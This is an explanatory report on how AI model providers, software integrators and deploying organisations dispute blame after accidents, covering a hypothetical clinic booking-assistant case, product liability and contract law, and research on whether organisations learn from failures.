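# Blame disputes between AI model providers and integrators after accidents, and their effect on safety learning

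## What do suppliers, integrators and deployers dispute after an accident?

Many products contain parts made by another company. A carmaker buys airbags, an aircraft maker buys engines, and a firm that sells software to hospitals may rent the language model inside its product. When such a product harms someone, the companies involved often disagree about whose work was at fault. The dispute affects more than who pays, because the same companies usually hold the records that would explain the accident, and they would have to repair the fault and warn others about it.

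A component maker supplies a physical or software part for another company's product. The integrator builds that part into the finished product, and the deployer, such as an airline, hospital or shop, uses the product. In AI, the part is usually a general-purpose model, and the company that trains it and sells access to it is called the model provider. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of organisations in which one company is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. The paper maps about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, but the map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. One company can hold several roles, as OpenAI does by providing models to others and running its own chatbot.

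The names of the roles are not settled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a particular use (called the integrator above), while the EU's AI Act applies the term to the organisation that uses the finished system.

In an invented case, a clinic runs a booking assistant that confirms, moves and cancels appointments. A software firm built the assistant on a language model that it rents from a model provider. When a doctor calls in sick, a receptionist tells the assistant to clear the afternoon's routine appointments. The assistant proposes eleven cancellations, the receptionist approves them, and the patients get a text message. Three of the appointments were urgent. One of those three patients has a blood clot, waits four days for a new slot and ends up in hospital.

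### Four claims that can all be true

The software firm says the component was defective. Nine days earlier, the provider had made a silent change to the model, updating it under the same name with no new version number or notice. The updated model more often fails to follow an instruction that comes early in a long text, and "never cancel urgent appointments" was such an instruction.

The provider answers that the firm integrated the model incorrectly. No language model follows every instruction every time, and the firm relied on a written instruction when a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked the cancellation.

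Both companies can also say that the clinic went outside the conditions of use, the limits and assumptions under which a maker says its part is safe. The provider's terms and the firm's manual restrict the assistant to routine appointments, but the clinic had also connected it to the urgent diary. Finally, everyone except the receptionist can blame user error, because the receptionist pressed the button without reading the list, even though the approval screen marked the urgent appointments in red.

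| Claim | Who tends to make it | Repair it points to | Whom the repair protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component was defective | Software firm, clinic | The provider corrects the model and tells its customers | Users of every product built on that model |
| It was built in wrongly | Provider, clinic | The software firm adds a check in ordinary code | Patients of every clinic that uses the assistant |
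| It was used outside its conditions of use | Provider, software firm | The clinic disconnects the urgent diary, or the firm makes the connection impossible | One clinic's patients, or those of all the firm's customers |
| The user erred | Provider, software firm, clinic managers | The clinic trains its staff, or the firm redesigns the approval screen | One clinic's patients, or those of all the firm's customers |

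The urgent appointments would not have been lost if any one of the four faults had been absent. Each company can therefore truthfully point to a real cause that was someone else's responsibility. Because any single repair would have prevented this accident, it is also easy to stop too early. Once the clinic has retrained its receptionists, everyone can treat the matter as closed, even though the model is unchanged and the check is still missing. A second clinic that lets the assistant run overnight, with nobody there to approve anything, will be exposed to both faults.

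Whether the model was "defective" depends on what the provider promised. If the provider's terms warn customers never to rely on instructions alone, behaviour that would otherwise be a defect counts as an integration error. A component maker can therefore reduce the number of defects it has to admit by narrowing its conditions of use, without changing the component.

Sometimes an accident happens even though every component meets its own maker's standard. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one company's speech-to-text model writes doctors' dictation into patient records, and another company's model uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that improves its model overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms spoken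 with certain accents. The sepsis estimates become less accurate, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Replacing it may not help, because a rival product that uses the same transcripts would inherit the same errors.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, compare such systems to a blended soup. When the soup tastes wrong, the combination may be at fault rather than any single ingredient. Both papers argue from illustrations, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

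### What would count as learning from the accident

Safety learning has three parts: disclosure of what happened, repair of the fault, and knowledge that prevents similar accidents elsewhere. A dispute could plausibly help or hinder each one.

Disclosure can be judged by when the provider's other customers learned that the update had made the model less likely to follow early instructions, and by whether the notice identified the update and the circumstances or only mentioned a resolved issue. A dispute helps disclosure if it brings out records that nobody would otherwise have published, as when the software firm clears itself by releasing side-by-side tests of the old and new models. It harms disclosure if a company withholds its logs because the other side could use them, or if the parties settle on condition of silence.

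The measures of repair are the time from accident to fix, how many of the contributing faults the fix reaches, and whether the same product fails the same way again. An accused company may repair its part quickly to look blameless, or leave it alone for fear that a repair will look like an admission. Other responses are easily mistaken for repair. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish stopping a harm, restoring the harmed party to its earlier position, paying compensation, and preventing the harm before it occurs. Even if the clinic switches the assistant off that afternoon, rebooks the patients and pays the one who went to hospital, every other clinic still has the faulty product.

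The spread of knowledge to other companies is the hardest part to observe. The best sign of it would be a change at a company outside the dispute. For example, a firm that makes a pharmacy assistant might read about the clinic accident and stop using written instructions as its only safeguard. The clearest sign of failure is the same accident happening in an unrelated product after the first one was understood.

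A slow repair during a dispute does not prove that the dispute slowed it, because accidents with complicated causes take longer to explain and also give companies more to argue about. Comparing similar faults with and without disputes gives better evidence. So do internal documents showing that a company knew the cause and withheld it, or a repair released the week after a settlement when engineers had finished it months before. Known cases also overrepresent lawsuits, because quiet settlements mostly leave no public record.

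### Cause, payment and prevention

Companies in a dispute tend to argue as though one answer would settle three questions: what caused the accident, who should pay for it, and who can best prevent the next one. In the clinic's case the answers differ. A root cause analysis, which traces an accident to the faults and decisions behind it, would list all four faults. The clinic may have to pay because the patient dealt only with the clinic, though this depends on the country's liability rules. The cheapest reliable prevention is probably for the software firm to add the missing check, which would block an urgent cancellation whichever model the software used.

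The distinction has an older form in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose taxonomy *What's my role?* (2024) applies to AI in safety-critical systems. It separates causal responsibility, legal liability, moral responsibility (whether someone deserves blame) and role responsibility (the duties that come with a job or position). *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the same four senses and treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability. That seems too strong, because a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause, as *What's my role?* notes. The familiar example is an employer who pays for an employee's mistake. If a party that caused nothing can still have to pay, a judgment or settlement is weak evidence about what went wrong.

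Role responsibility can fail before any accident. *What's my role?* mentions duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Someone should have tested the booking assistant after the model update, but the provider assumed its customers test their own products, the software firm assumed the provider tests its updates, and the clinic did not know about the update.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide, offers a rule for dividing up the work of prevention. An organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. Here, the provider would announce and test its updates, and the software firm would guard urgent appointments. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility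 by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. In a dispute, either scheme, though sensible in principle, would depend mainly on each company's account of its own capabilities, and a company that wants to avoid a task has an incentive to say another was better placed to do it.

Having to pay compensation gives a company a reason to take care, so payment and prevention can be treated together when the company that pays can also fix the problem. This doesn't work when a clinic pays, because the clinic can't retrain the model.

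### Why each company sees only part of the system

These questions are harder to settle because usually no company can see the whole supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the point beyond which a given company cannot see the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing of the connections beyond that. It also has only partial information about the companies it does know. Providers may not know the settings in which customers use their models, and the organisations that deploy and use a model typically have no access to the model itself and often little information about its training and testing.

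The provider's engineers see requests from a software firm but cannot tell from them that a cancelled slot was urgent. The software firm can read its own instructions and logs but cannot inspect what changed inside the model. The clinic sees only the eleven cancellations. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to a language model and can see only the ones it wrote. When the assistant ignores the firm's rule about urgent appointments, the firm therefore cannot rule out a conflict with a provider instruction it has never read.

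More openness would help with some of this. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when the technologies interact. Disclosure duties can deal with confidentiality, but a company can't report a risk it hasn't noticed, and risks from interaction may not show until the product is in use. Publishing the model also helps only partly, because the software around an open model can remain a black box, as Neumann and Singh observe. That software, the harness, includes the model's instructions, tools and permissions. Two of the clinic's four faults, the missing check and the link to the urgent diary, are in the harness.

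For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and universities. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always placed responsibility for dealing with it elsewhere in the supply chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer makes gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built machine-translation demonstrations from existing parts, believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company was glad to have programme managers between him and the users, but uneasy about depending on Facebook's platform.

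Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the inside of anyone else's. This is a reasonable way to build large systems, but engineers also learn from it where their concern may stop. The interviews covered responsible-AI guidelines and possible harms rather than disputed accidents, so they show attitudes before anything has gone wrong. Widder and Nafus took the translation engineer's remarks as statements of fact, not excuses, which suggests that the parties to a later dispute may sincerely hold their positions long before the accident.

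Sincere disagreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers use their service agreements to keep control over how customers use a model while disclaiming legal accountability for the results. In *No One to Blame* (2026), Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues draw on a literature review and 27 expert interviews, and add that some organisations benefit from unclear accountability and maintain it. They also argue that in some arrangements of companies and systems, nobody can be held accountable for the outcome, however hard anyone tries. Even if they are right, finding out that the booking assistant lost an instruction, and adding a check, requires much less than holding someone accountable.

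The two explanations call for different remedies. If companies blame each other because they can't see what happens elsewhere in the supply chain, better communication between them should settle many disputes early. Widder and Nafus suggest that each company add to a model's documentation as the model passes down the chain, and that customers question their AI suppliers the way buyers of physical goods do. But if companies blame each other because confusion benefits them, they will use better communication to pass on whatever clears them. Both explanations can be true at once, since the provider may not know what its update did to a clinic's bookings and may also prefer not to find out.

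## How do liability and contracts reward blaming the other company?

Before a company investigates an accident, it can often estimate what the findings might cost it. Product liability law determines whom the victim can sue, and the contracts between the companies determine who ultimately pays. The rules of evidence determine whether a company's repairs or internal reports can be used against it.

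### The component maker's defence

In the United States, the main rule for component makers is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which courts often adopt. It makes a component maker liable for harm from a finished product if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise the victim has to seek compensation from the integrator.

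The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) illustrates the rule. Davis, a worker in a microwave-oven factory, reached into a metal press to clear scrap. Komatsu had supplied the press with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when interrupted. But the factory's owner, Sharp, used a layout in which a robot stood in the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. A colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb. Orii, which had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications, settled. A federal court rejected the claims against Komatsu, and Davis's expert made clear that he was criticising the line, not the press as a stand-alone machine. When a federal appeals court asked whether Tennessee law contained a component-parts rule, the state's Supreme Court adopted section 5 and found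 that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine.

The usual justification is that suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts in every customer's line of business to check designs they had no part in. This is a serious concern. DuPont was the defendant in seven of the decisions that the Tennessee court cited, after another company used its Teflon in jaw implants that failed. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that new implant inventions fell sharply after legal risk rose for suppliers of implant materials. A supplier that earns little from a use may stop selling its product for that use.

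The rule also gives a component maker two bad incentives. In a dispute, it benefits from arguing that the part worked and the integrator misused it. *Products liability* (Veen, 2009) ranks this argument among the main defences. The component maker also benefits from having stayed out of the integrator's design. The official comments on section 5 weaken this second incentive, because technical advice alone does not count as substantial participation. A model provider's engineer who answers a question about the clinic's booking assistant is probably safe. A team that spends a month redesigning the assistant with the software firm may not be, although that team is the most likely to notice the missing check on urgent appointments.

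Both companies contribute to some failures. The National Law Review describes a switch that failed only if it had constant power, it was not mounted vertically downward, and the brake system produced a strong enough vacuum. The court applied the component-parts rule in the supplier's favour. That settled who could be sued, but a switch that tolerated all three conditions would also have prevented the failure.

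### An AI case that ended before trial

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied the rule to AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI, died by suicide. The app's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before they left. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a component-maker claim against Google proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google responded that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

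The court ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court established what Google had contributed or whether its contribution mattered. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. Because lawmakers and the press were also pressing the company by then, the case is weak evidence that liability produced the change. It is stronger evidence that settlements can limit disclosure, since this one ended the only process that could have forced both companies to produce their records about the same product.

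### Europe lets the victim choose whom to sue

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) approaches liability from the victim's side. It covers products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). A directive binds private companies only through national law, and that legislation is behind schedule. In late summer 2026 the law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted three member states that had finished putting the directive into national law and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

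Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and a component can be intangible. A rented language model appears to fit these definitions, although no court has ruled on this yet. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the component's maker and the integrator can be jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim can collect the whole sum from either.

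So the patient with the blood clot could sue the software firm alone. The firm could not reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the clinic, because a third party's mistake does not reduce what a liable company owes. It also could not rely on a contract that limits its liability, or avoid a finding of defect simply by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual. This last rule limits how far a company can reduce what counts as a defect by narrowing the conditions of use.

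Many US states have limited joint and several liability, so that each defendant pays only its own share. A defendant there can pay less by blaming a company that is not in court, a tactic American lawyers call the empty-chair defence. The European rule stops a company from reducing what it owes the victim this way, but the companies can still dispute who should bear the cost. Once the software firm has paid, it can pursue the provider under national law. The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so the contract between the companies may well decide how much the software firm recovers.

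The directive also gives the provider, as a component maker, a defence if it can prove that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the integrator's instructions. In the clinic's case, the provider would point to the missing check. Because it bears the burden of proof, the provider has reason to collect evidence about its customer's design, which could bring useful facts into court. But when a provider asks friendly questions about how a customer uses the model, it may later use the answers in its defence.

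A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that appeared after the product went on sale, but it cannot use that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, including one it authorised another company to supply. The software firm would therefore be liable to the patient for the provider's unannounced update if the firm had agreed to receive updates, which gives integrators a reason to demand notice. Reed Smith advises companies to state in their supplier contracts who is responsible for safety updates, and to secure access to information they may need in their defence. If companies follow that advice, liability will have led to some disclosure before any accident happens.

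The directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property that people use only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to cover the losses its own agent causes. Contracts and ordinary national law determine who bears such losses.

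### Contracts move the bill downstream

According to the law firm Penningtons, in *AI liability enters the real world*, a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce points the same way for England and Wales. Commercial parties are likely to keep allocating AI risk mainly by contract, with disputes over negligence arising where the contract doesn't settle the issue.

Under their 2025 standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied their services "as is" and gave no warranty that outputs would be accurate. Both capped their general liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Both offered an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal claims, for intellectual-property infringement but not for injuries or money that an agent loses. Large customers can negotiate different terms.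 Contracts for hospital software have contained similar clauses.

Customers also indemnified providers. OpenAI's customers agreed to cover third-party claims arising from the applications they built. Anthropic's customers agreed to cover claims arising from the data they supplied or from use that broke the rules. A clause like Anthropic's gives the provider a financial reason to show that the customer broke the usage policy, because the customer may then have to pay for the provider's defence as well as its own.

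The cap matters even when nobody disputes the cause. Suppose the booking-assistant firm pays 30,000 euros a year for the model and owes injured patients 2 million. If its contract contains an enforceable cap of this kind, the firm can recover at most 30,000 euros from the provider, even with complete proof that the model caused the accident. A careful root cause analysis could cost more than that. The firm would still have reason to work around the fault in its own product, but little financial reason to prove the fault to the provider, whose other customers are also exposed to it.

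### When a repair looks like an admission

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses the fear that a repair made after an accident will count as an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody may use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A court may still admit it as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

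The protection has two gaps that matter in a dispute between companies. First, many courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own repairs. In *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), an injured worker sued the maker of a machine that the worker's employer modified after the accident. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard about the modifications because the employer was not the defendant. On this reading, if the patient sued only the software firm, the provider's decision to reverse its update could become evidence. Second, in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), another appeals court held that the rule covers remedial measures but not the investigation that precedes them. A company can therefore change the product with some protection, but explaining in writing why the change was necessary is riskier. Other companies need that explanation, because the repair fixes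 only the product concerned. US law separately limits the use of official air-accident reports in court.

Lawyers disagree about how much rules excluding evidence of later repairs affect behaviour. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases, reasoning that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a fault in place just to keep one repair out of evidence. That seems right for a fault that keeps injuring people, but it is less convincing for a rare AI failure, where the next accident may be years away or may look unrelated.

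Under the directive, European courts may consider a recall or other safety intervention when deciding whether a product was defective, but neither a recall nor a better later version proves a defect by itself. The directive has no such rule for internal explanations. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not protect in-house lawyers' legal communications from disclosure, which gives employees another reason to write less down.

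### How accurate does blame have to be?

Suppose a provider and a software firm each have one fault. Each fault has a 15% chance of causing a loss of 100, so the average loss is 15. Each company can remove its own fault for 10, so removing both is worthwhile.

If the companies split every loss equally, removing a fault costs its owner 10 but saves it only 7.5, so neither company pays for the repair. Each then bears an average of 15, half from its own fault and half from the other's, although each would bear only 10 if both removed their faults. A company that acts alone does worst, with an average cost of 17.5, because it pays for its repair and still bears half of the losses from the other company's fault.

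Now suppose that an investigator charges each loss to one company, choosing the company at fault with probability *q* and the innocent one otherwise. Removing a fault saves the company at fault 15*q*, so it does so only if *q* is above two thirds. If the investigator is right 60% of the time, which is better than chance, neither company removes its faults.

| How the companies divide each loss | Average saving from removing one's own fault | Worth spending 10? |
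|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 7.5 | No |
| Investigator is right 60% of the time | 9 | No |
| Investigator is right 80% of the time | 12 | Yes |
| Investigator is right 80% of the time, and a contract caps payment at 20 | 2.4 | No |
| Perfect investigation of a random half of accidents, equal split for the rest | 11.25 | Yes |

The capped company would not act even if the investigator were always right, because it could never save more than 3. The other company bears the remaining 80 of any loss the investigator correctly traces to the capped one, so it would pay up to 12 for a safeguard against the capped company's fault, if one exists. The best argument for the provider's terms is that the integrator may be able to block a bad output more cheaply than the provider can prevent it. That argument fails where the integrator can't see the fault, or where hundreds of integrators each have to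 build the same safeguard.

A company can also contest blame instead of repairing a fault. If an investigator is right 80% of the time, the company would remove its fault. But suppose that after an accident it can hire a lawyer who charges 5 and reduces the chance of a correct finding to 60%. Leaving the fault in place then costs an average of 0.15 × (60 + 5), or 9.75, which is slightly less than the repair, so the company leaves it and plans to contest the finding. The other side would presumably hire a lawyer too, and the result would depend on who argues better.

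The example assumes that each accident has one culprit. In a case like the clinic's, each company can wait for another to pay for a repair. Assigning blame more accurately doesn't solve this, because every accusation is already true. Agreeing before an accident on which company must guard against which failure would help more.

Chao, Iravani and Savaskan (2009), in *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts*, analysed two contracts under which a manufacturer and a supplier share the cost of recalls. Under one, the companies conduct root cause analysis only selectively, while under the other they always conduct it and the company at fault bears part of the cost. Both contracts can lead both companies to put in the ideal amount of effort, but the selective one yields higher profits for the manufacturer and for the whole supply chain.

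The last row of the table shows that, with an equal split as the default, perfect investigation of just over a third of accidents is enough to make both repairs worthwhile. Investigating every accident may therefore be unnecessary. But the selection has to be random, or at least outside the companies' control after the event, because a company that already knows what its logs contain will ask for the investigations it expects to win. The result also covers only incentives, so two companies could follow the contract, make the right repairs, and still leave almost two thirds of their accidents unexplained. That is a loss for safety learning, since an uninvestigated accident may involve a fault that neither company has thought of.

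Chao and colleagues also found that when a manufacturer doesn't know how good its supplier's part is, offering the supplier a menu of contracts reduces the cost of this ignorance and improves quality. These results all come from a mathematical model in which root cause analysis can identify the company responsible for a failure and the contract can then make that company pay. The second condition doesn't hold under AI providers' standard terms, which cap liability at low amounts.

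### When silence counts as guilt

Suppose one company holds a log that would raise its share of a $100 loss from 50% to 90%. Revealing the log would cost that company $40 and save the other $40, so disclosure would only move money between them. The safety benefit would go mostly to people outside the dispute, such as the provider's other customers, who pay the company holding the log nothing for revealing it.

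Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, show why a company may gain nothing by hiding a log. They study sellers who know more than buyers, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose everyone knows that a log exists, and that it shows the holder's proper share of liability to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, each equally likely. If outsiders assume the average of 50 whenever a company stays silent, holders of the 10 and 30 logs will reveal them. Outsiders will then assume that a silent company's share is 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70, so the holder of the 50 log will reveal it too. That raises the average to 80, and the holder of the 70 log will do the same. Only the holder of the 90 log stays silent, and outsiders now assume its share is 90, so it no longer saves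 40 by hiding the log.

This chain of inference fails if outsiders can't tell whether a log exists. Suppose half of all companies have no log, and their proper share averages 50. The holders of the three best logs still reveal them, but the holders of the 70 and 90 logs can stay silent and pass for companies without one. Outsiders then assign a silent company a share of about 59, so hiding the worst log reduces its holder's share by about 31. This uncertainty is common with AI companies, because outsiders rarely know what a provider keeps, and some business customers ask it to keep nothing.

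Withholding a log is also weak evidence that it is damaging if the holder has another good reason to keep it private, such as a trade secret or patients' privacy, or if the reader couldn't understand it. The dispute may also settle before anyone asks for the log. And a company that has not examined its logs can truthfully say that it doesn't know what they show. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, because a seller can avoid bad news by not testing. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller may test because buyers would suspect an untested product.

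European law lets courts infer a defect from missing evidence in some cases. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption can apply if the product lacks logging that the law requires, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from keeping no records. The defendant may try to rebut either presumption. US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e), a judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

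These rules help the claimant more than they help other companies. The European duty arises only once a claim is in court, and judges can restrict access to documents and hearings to protect trade secrets. Member states must publish final appeal judgments, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database, but a case that settles early produces no judgment to publish, so integrators outside the case may never hear of the accident.

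### The case for liability

This doesn't show that companies would learn more without liability. In the example, a company that never pays has no financial reason to remove its fault. A company that expects to pay half will still make every repair that costs less than 7.5, so a fixed equal split prevents only the worthwhile repairs that cost between 7.5 and 15.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* sets out the argument that liability gives companies a direct reason to find risks and test for them before release. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that US courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks even negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Some older evidence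 supports this. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared US industries and found that higher liability costs were associated with more product research up to a point, but with less when those costs were very high.

Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that the companies developing the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that courts can assign it without knowing how a model works internally. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This would help victims and make it harder for a company to use confusion about the cause to escape liability. It would also let a case end with a payment but no explanation of why the car failed to stop.

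Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, worry that strict liability may deter companies from using AI agents, because the risk is too large if they cannot trace an agent's actions or insure against them. The paper proposes a registry and technical records that tie each agent to a legally responsible person. Whether or not that design is practical, better records would raise *q*, on which repairs in the example depend.

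European politicians still disagree about whether AI needs new liability rules. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, argued that the AI Act is enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

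A charger is an easier case because one company can usually find the fault and withdraw the product. With AI products, liability probably does more to get faults fixed than to spread knowledge about them. A provider that fears another claim has good reason to search its logs and reverse a bad update, but little reason to tell its other customers why their products had been malfunctioning.

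## Do organisations learn less when they can blame someone else?

Money is one reason a company might learn little from an accident. Another is that its engineers may sincerely believe another company caused it, and so see nothing of their own to fix. In psychology, an attribution is a person's explanation for an outcome. An internal attribution traces a failure to the ability or effort of the person who failed, while an external one traces it to luck, a difficult task or somebody else. People tend to explain their own failures externally and other people's internally. Someone who thinks a failure was outside their control has less reason to change anything.

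Most of the direct evidence concerns individuals. Whether it applies to companies depends partly on whether a company's official explanation guides what its engineers do.

### When people are unsure whose failure it was

Myers, Staats and Gino (2014), in *'My Bad!'*, tested the idea most directly. They proposed that people are more likely to accept a failure as their own when responsibility for it is clear, and that accepting it makes them work harder to learn and improve. Workplace and laboratory data supported this. If the same holds for companies, those involved in the clinic's accident will probably learn less from it, because each can honestly doubt that the failure was its own.

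The study is about individuals' explanations and effort, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether organisations repair their products. Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked co-author Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct, and the findings did not concern *'My Bad!'* or the study of surgeons described below, which she also co-wrote.

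People can revise their first explanation of a failure. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people who had failed at a task went through a structured review of what had happened. They became better at recognising their own part in the failure, and the more they recognised it, the more they improved. Ayelet Fishbach's review, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026), concludes that people learn less from failure than from success, but still learn from mistakes, especially when they get corrective feedback. In a supply chain, the other side in the dispute often holds that feedback.

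### What heart surgeons learned from deaths

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts as they took up a new kind of bypass surgery, which doesn't require stopping the heart. The data cover 6,516 operations between October 1999 and September 2009. A death in hospital, which happened in about 3% of cases, counted as a failure. The analysis allowed for differences between surgeons and hospitals, the patient's illnesses and the date. The estimates in the 2012 working-paper version translate into these changes in the odds that a surgeon's next patient would die:

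| Each earlier event | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|
| One of the surgeon's own patients died | About 19% higher |
| One of the surgeon's own patients survived | About 0.7% lower |
| A colleague's patient died at the same hospital | About 3.5% lower |
| A patient died at another hospital | No statistically significant change |

The surgeons still improved overall, because about 32 patients survived for each one who died. The benefit from colleagues' failures is less certain than the two effects of a surgeon's own record, because it meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. Surgeons also learned more from their own failures if they had more previous successes or if their colleagues had failed more often.

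KC and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that surgeons blame circumstances when their own patients die, but blame the surgeon when someone else's patient dies. But the data don't include any explanations from the surgeons. A surgeon who took on sicker patients over time would also show deaths followed by more deaths. Patients' measured risk had no significant correlation with a surgeon's past failures, though unmeasured risk could have changed. The estimate is also based on only about 195 deaths among 71 surgeons, an average of fewer than three each.

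Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?* describes a larger 2024 study of 307 heart surgeons at 133 hospitals between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons learned from their own failures, but only up to a threshold, which was higher for those with elite training or specialised expertise. So the claim that people don't learn from their own failures is too strong, even within heart surgery.

The Massachusetts results suggest that a hospital can learn from a death even when the surgeon explains it away, because the surgeon's colleagues improve. Other hospitals do not seem to benefit. This is weak evidence, since KC and colleagues included them to rule out industry-wide changes, but it is discouraging for the spread of knowledge between companies.

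Companies in a dispute may not learn from each other's failures as the surgeons apparently did from their colleagues', because the surgeons were all performing the same operation, while a model provider and a software firm do different work. A provider that regards the clinic's accident as the software firm's failure may learn how to avoid mistakes in building a booking assistant, which isn't its job, but it would learn nothing about announcing updates.

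### A method that finds learning in random data

Many statistical studies of organisations relate the chance of failure to running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied this method to 1,000 randomly generated histories, each with 1,000 attempts and a constant 1% chance of failure, so no learning could have occurred. Most of the histories still gave statistically significant results, typically suggesting that past failures had improved performance.

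This happens because, if a history is cut after each failure, every piece except perhaps the last is a run of successes ending in a failure. The failure therefore always comes when that piece's count of successes is highest, and the calculation estimates that successes make failure more likely. Since the history has no overall trend, the calculation has to offset this by estimating that past failures make failure less likely. The running totals also wander in a way that standard significance tests don't allow for, so too many results appear significant.

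The paper also examines liver transplants in the United States. The usual method showed strong learning from failure, but the effect was about twice as strong in random data built to resemble the transplant records. A safer statistical method, which uses only recent operations, showed no direct evidence of learning in more than 111,000 transplants. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a usual risk of about 1%. The records identify the centre but not the surgeon, so they can't show whether individual surgeons learned.

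The paper lists the study of Massachusetts surgeons among those that use similar methods. But the bias makes people seem to learn from failures, so it can't easily explain why the surgeons' own failures appeared to make them worse. The significance of that result may still be overstated.

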